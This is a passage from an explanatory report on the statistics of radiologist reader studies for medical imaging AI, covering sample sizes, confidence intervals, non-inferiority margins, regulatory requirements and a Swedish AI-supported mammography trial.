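| 3 | 200 | ±0.064 | ±0.068 |
| 9 | 2,000 | ±0.019 | ±0.023 |
| 3 | 2,000 | ±0.020 | ±0.031 |

With 200 cases, calculating the confidence interval from the cases alone makes little difference, because the cases cause most of the uncertainty. With 2,000 cases and three radiologists, that interval is a third too narrow and makes three radiologists look almost as informative as nine. The correct interval for three radiologists is wider still, because these figures leave out the extra allowance that statisticians make for very small groups.

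By the same calculation, a team with nine radiologists and 2,000 cases in each country could measure the change in the lead between countries to about ±0.033 if each country had its own radiologists. The margin could narrow to about ±0.027 if the same nine read both sets and their leads did not depend on the country.

A confidence interval that looks too narrow is a reason to check the analysis. Anderson and colleagues report that the AI's help raised the doctors' AUC by 0.101, with an interval from 0.101 to 0.102, although they used the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method, which accounts for variation between readers and cases. Their planning assumed just over 90% power to detect a change of 0.04, which implies an interval of roughly ±0.024, so the published interval can't include that variation. The improvement is probably still real, since all 24 doctors did better with the AI.

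### How many radiologists and cases?

Hillis and Schartz work through an example with five radiologists who read two types of MRI scan from 114 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05, a new study with five radiologists would need 213 cases, and one with six would need 170. With three radiologists, the number in CheXpert's benchmark group, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

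A study needs fewer cases if its conclusions cover only the radiologists who took part. With five radiologists, 126 cases are enough for such a conclusion. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four radiologists for any conclusion about radiologists in general, and advise teams with fewer to limit their conclusions to those who took part. The numbers needed depend on the finding and on how much the readers vary, so a two-country study should first run a small pilot in each country.

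Free software for these calculations includes Hillis and Schartz's program and the package described in *MRMCaov for R User Guide*. The FDA distributes its own, iMRMC, which *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) lists among the agency's regulatory science tools.

### Non-inferiority margins

A study that finds no significant difference between a model and radiologists has not shown that the model is as good, because the study may have been too small to detect one. A non-inferiority test addresses this. The team decides beforehand how much worse the model could be and still be acceptable, which is called the margin. The model passes only if the confidence interval for the difference in performance excludes any shortfall as large as the margin.

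CheXzero's mean MCC was 0.007 below the radiologists', with an interval from 0.043 below to 0.034 above. The model would count as matching them with a margin of 0.05 but not with one of 0.04. Tiu and colleagues set no margin, so readers have to choose one after seeing the result to decide whether CheXzero "matched" radiologists.

A study must be large to test a small margin. In Hillis and Schartz's example, five radiologists and 213 cases are enough to show that a new test is less than 0.03 worse than the old one, if it is actually 0.02 better. If the two are equally good, the study would need at least 2.8 times as many cases, or about 590.

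The same margin can also mean different things in different countries if it is set on agreement, MCC or F1, because all three depend on prevalence. In the prostate trials, a program that cleared every patient would have met the margin for agreement. Separate margins for sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem. To set them, the team must also decide how many extra missed pneumothoraces and extra false alarms it would accept.

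### What regulators and reporting rules ask for

The FDA can approve a device on foreign data alone if the data apply to American patients and medical practice, the investigators are competent, and the agency can check the data. These are the conditions for premarket approval, the strictest route, but much imaging software, including Anderson and colleagues' product, takes the lighter 510(k) route. Medical practice is the harder condition for a foreign reader study to meet, because an AI that outperforms radiologists who recall few patients may not outperform radiologists who recall many.

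The EU's AI Act requires the data behind high-risk AI systems to reflect the geographical setting where people will use them, as far as the system's purpose requires. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which should include most medical imaging software. The requirement concerns data, so a developer could meet it without comparing the model with any local radiologists.

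Researchers who follow STARD-AI, a 2025 checklist for papers on the accuracy of diagnostic AI, describe their datasets, how they ran the AI and possible sources of bias. STARD-AI extends an older checklist, STARD, which Basar and colleagues still followed in 2026. Following a checklist makes a study's weaknesses easier to see but does not prevent them. Basar and colleagues reported the number of pneumothoraces at each hospital, so readers can tell that most came from Izmir.

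### What a reader study cannot show

Radiologists in a reader study know that no patient depends on their answers, so they may read differently than in practice. *Test set mammography data can reasonably describe actual clinical reporting* summarises work by Soh, Lee, McEntee and colleagues that compared radiologists' test results with their everyday reports. Agreement was 0.69 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect, which is close to the baseline of 0.77. It was lowest when the test left out earlier images, and sensitivity may have been higher in the test than in practice.

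Even a well-designed reader study cannot show how a model affects patients once doctors start using it. Doctors may ignore correct alerts or accept wrong ones, and finding more disease does not always help the patient. Measuring the effect on patients requires a trial that randomly assigns them to care with or without AI.

The largest example in breast screening is a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while the usual two radiologists without AI detected 73.8%. Using AI did not increase false alarms, and in the interim results it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

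Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with 106,000 women. These are often the fast-growing cancers that screening most needs to catch. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm.

The trial compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists, so it did not test whether the AI alone reads mammograms as well as a radiologist. Its result also depends on the Swedish practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a trial there could find a larger or smaller benefit from the same software.
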